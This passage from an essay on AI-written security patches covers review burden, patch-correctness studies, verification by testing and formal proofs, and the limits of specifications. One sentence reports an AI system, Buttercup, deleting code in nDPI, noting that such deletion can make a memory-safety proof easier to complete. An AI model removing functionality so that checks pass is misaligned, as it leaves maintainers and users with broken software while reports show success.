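The guide also has chapters on writing and verifying fixes, though Wheeler says their tips improve the odds without guaranteeing anything. The warning about complex flaws includes no rule for telling them from simple ones in advance, so the maintainer has to make a hard decision. The mruby crash looked like a missing check in the virtual machine until someone traced it to the compiler. A maintainer who sorts flaws by how simple the crash report looks will sometimes send complex ones to an AI system.

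### Whether reviewing saves any work

Following even good advice takes time, and maintainers have little to spare. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) divides the work into scanning, triage, developing and releasing fixes, and getting users to install them, and describes significant strain on maintainers. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, call AI both an enormous opportunity and a growing operational challenge. If AI also writes the patches, the backlog may shift to the people who have to review them.

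Mierczuk and colleagues think it will, at least for complex flaws, because judging such a patch takes about as much understanding as writing one. At the rate in their study, a reviewer would read nearly four patches for every clean one.

This argument partly overlooks that a human-written security patch also needs a reviewer. Since a person reviews the patch either way, an AI system saves the author's time even if reviewing is as hard as writing. The kernel's rules reduce that saving by requiring the submitter to understand the whole patch before a maintainer sees it. This is probably deliberate, because someone has to do the work of understanding the patch, and the rules assign it to the person who wants the change.

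Zhang and colleagues' study also gives a little evidence on how long reading takes. Its reviewers spent two person-weeks on the patches behind 110 passing results, an average of less than an hour each. But the flaws were planted and many were simple, and nobody timed a programmer writing fixes for the same ones.

Responding to the study in comments that 1Password published, Anthropic says the problem is that patch generation has outpaced verification. It says verification should rest on running the patched program rather than inspecting the code, with experts making the final decision for now. The aim is to reject most bad patches before a person has to read any.

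PatchBench gives a rough idea of how much reading stricter checks could save reviewers. Its best agent stopped the original proof of concept in about 207 of 213 tasks. If every patch that the stricter checks rejected was really wrong, a reviewer given all 207 patches would find about 117 good ones and 90 bad ones. If patches first had to pass the full set of crashing inputs, harmless inputs and project tests, the reviewer would read only 126, of which about nine would be bad.

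Most maintainers can't get the full benefit, because they have no reference patch for a new flaw. The weaker checks they can use should still filter out many bad patches, but would help least with flaws that don't cause a crash, like the one in SharePoint's login check.

Anthropic, like 1Password, has an interest in the answer, because it sells the models that write the patches. The two disagree less than they seem to, since both want an expert to make the final decision. 1Password's argument is strongest for a maintainer who has only a proof of concept and no time to build better tests, and Anthropic's for a project that already has a good fuzzer and a thorough test suite.

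An early sign from one part of the kernel suggests that maintainers can catch up. Torvalds (2026), announcing *Linux 7.4-rc2* in November, wrote that AI-driven fixes had become so common that he would stop mentioning them. The maintainer of bpf had told him that fixes there were now arriving faster than new reports, but Torvalds didn't think most other areas had reached that point. A shrinking queue also doesn't show that the fixes are complete.

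### Proofs for 123 libraries

The strongest check is a formal proof, which can cover every input. Someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads outside its own memory", and writes a chain of logical steps from the program's code to that property. Software checks each step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. This makes writing proofs a good job for a language model.

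Proofs of this kind used to take far too much work for most projects. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that, in a project with its partner Theorem, its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude found a bug and patched it before completing the proof.

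Those cases matter most here because the proof then checks the patch. A valid proof covers every input within its scope, including variants nobody has thought of, so a narrow guard near the crash wouldn't pass. If the project reran the proof after each later change, it would also detect when developers undid the fix, as WebKit's did in 2016, provided the proof covered that kind of flaw.

The scope needs careful reading, though. One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Each part of that sentence is a limit:

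- **Single-threaded** leaves out errors that occur only when parts of a program run at the same time.
- **Test programs** may use the library differently from the products that include it.
- **Up to a set size** leaves out larger inputs. The mruby flaw appeared when an assignment had exactly 13 arguments, so a proof that stopped at 12 would have been true and would have missed it.
- **A memory error** is only one kind of failure. The libavif patch that produced the wrong colours could have passed.

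The last limit matters most for AI-written patches, because deleting code, as Buttercup did in nDPI, can make a proof of memory safety easier to complete. A project that relies on such proofs therefore still needs to test that the program does what it is supposed to do.

### What a specification leaves out

Proving more about a program may not remove these limits. In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs* (2026), the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no specification ever states perfectly what people want from a program. He gives the example of a proof that a program can't leak secrets as long as its input is safe. The program downloads its input from trusted websites, and an attacker takes over one of them. The proof is still correct, but its condition no longer holds.

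The February 2026 fix for Windows Shell shows how a specification can also leave out a harm. Suppose Microsoft had proved that no shortcut could run code before SmartScreen checked it. On Dahan's account, that property may well have been true after the fix, and Windows would still have sent the user's password hash to the attacker's server. A proof could have ruled out that leak only if someone had thought to include it in the specification.

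Saxe's second objection is that modern programs depend on systems run by other organisations that don't share their code. A proof about the whole arrangement has to simplify the parts whose code is unavailable, and attackers can exploit those simplifications.

None of this undermines the 123 proofs within their scope. Saxe counts memory corruption among the easy bugs, because a program shouldn't read outside its memory, whatever its purpose. He expects cheap, very capable AI to find and fix such bugs with little human help. The hard bugs depend on rules that may not be written down. In one of his examples, only doctors who are US citizens may see a database's patient records, but the program also admits nurse practitioners who are citizens. An AI system could write a patch that excludes the nurse practitioners, or leave the program alone and prove that it admits exactly those two groups,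 but somebody at the hospital has to say which is right.
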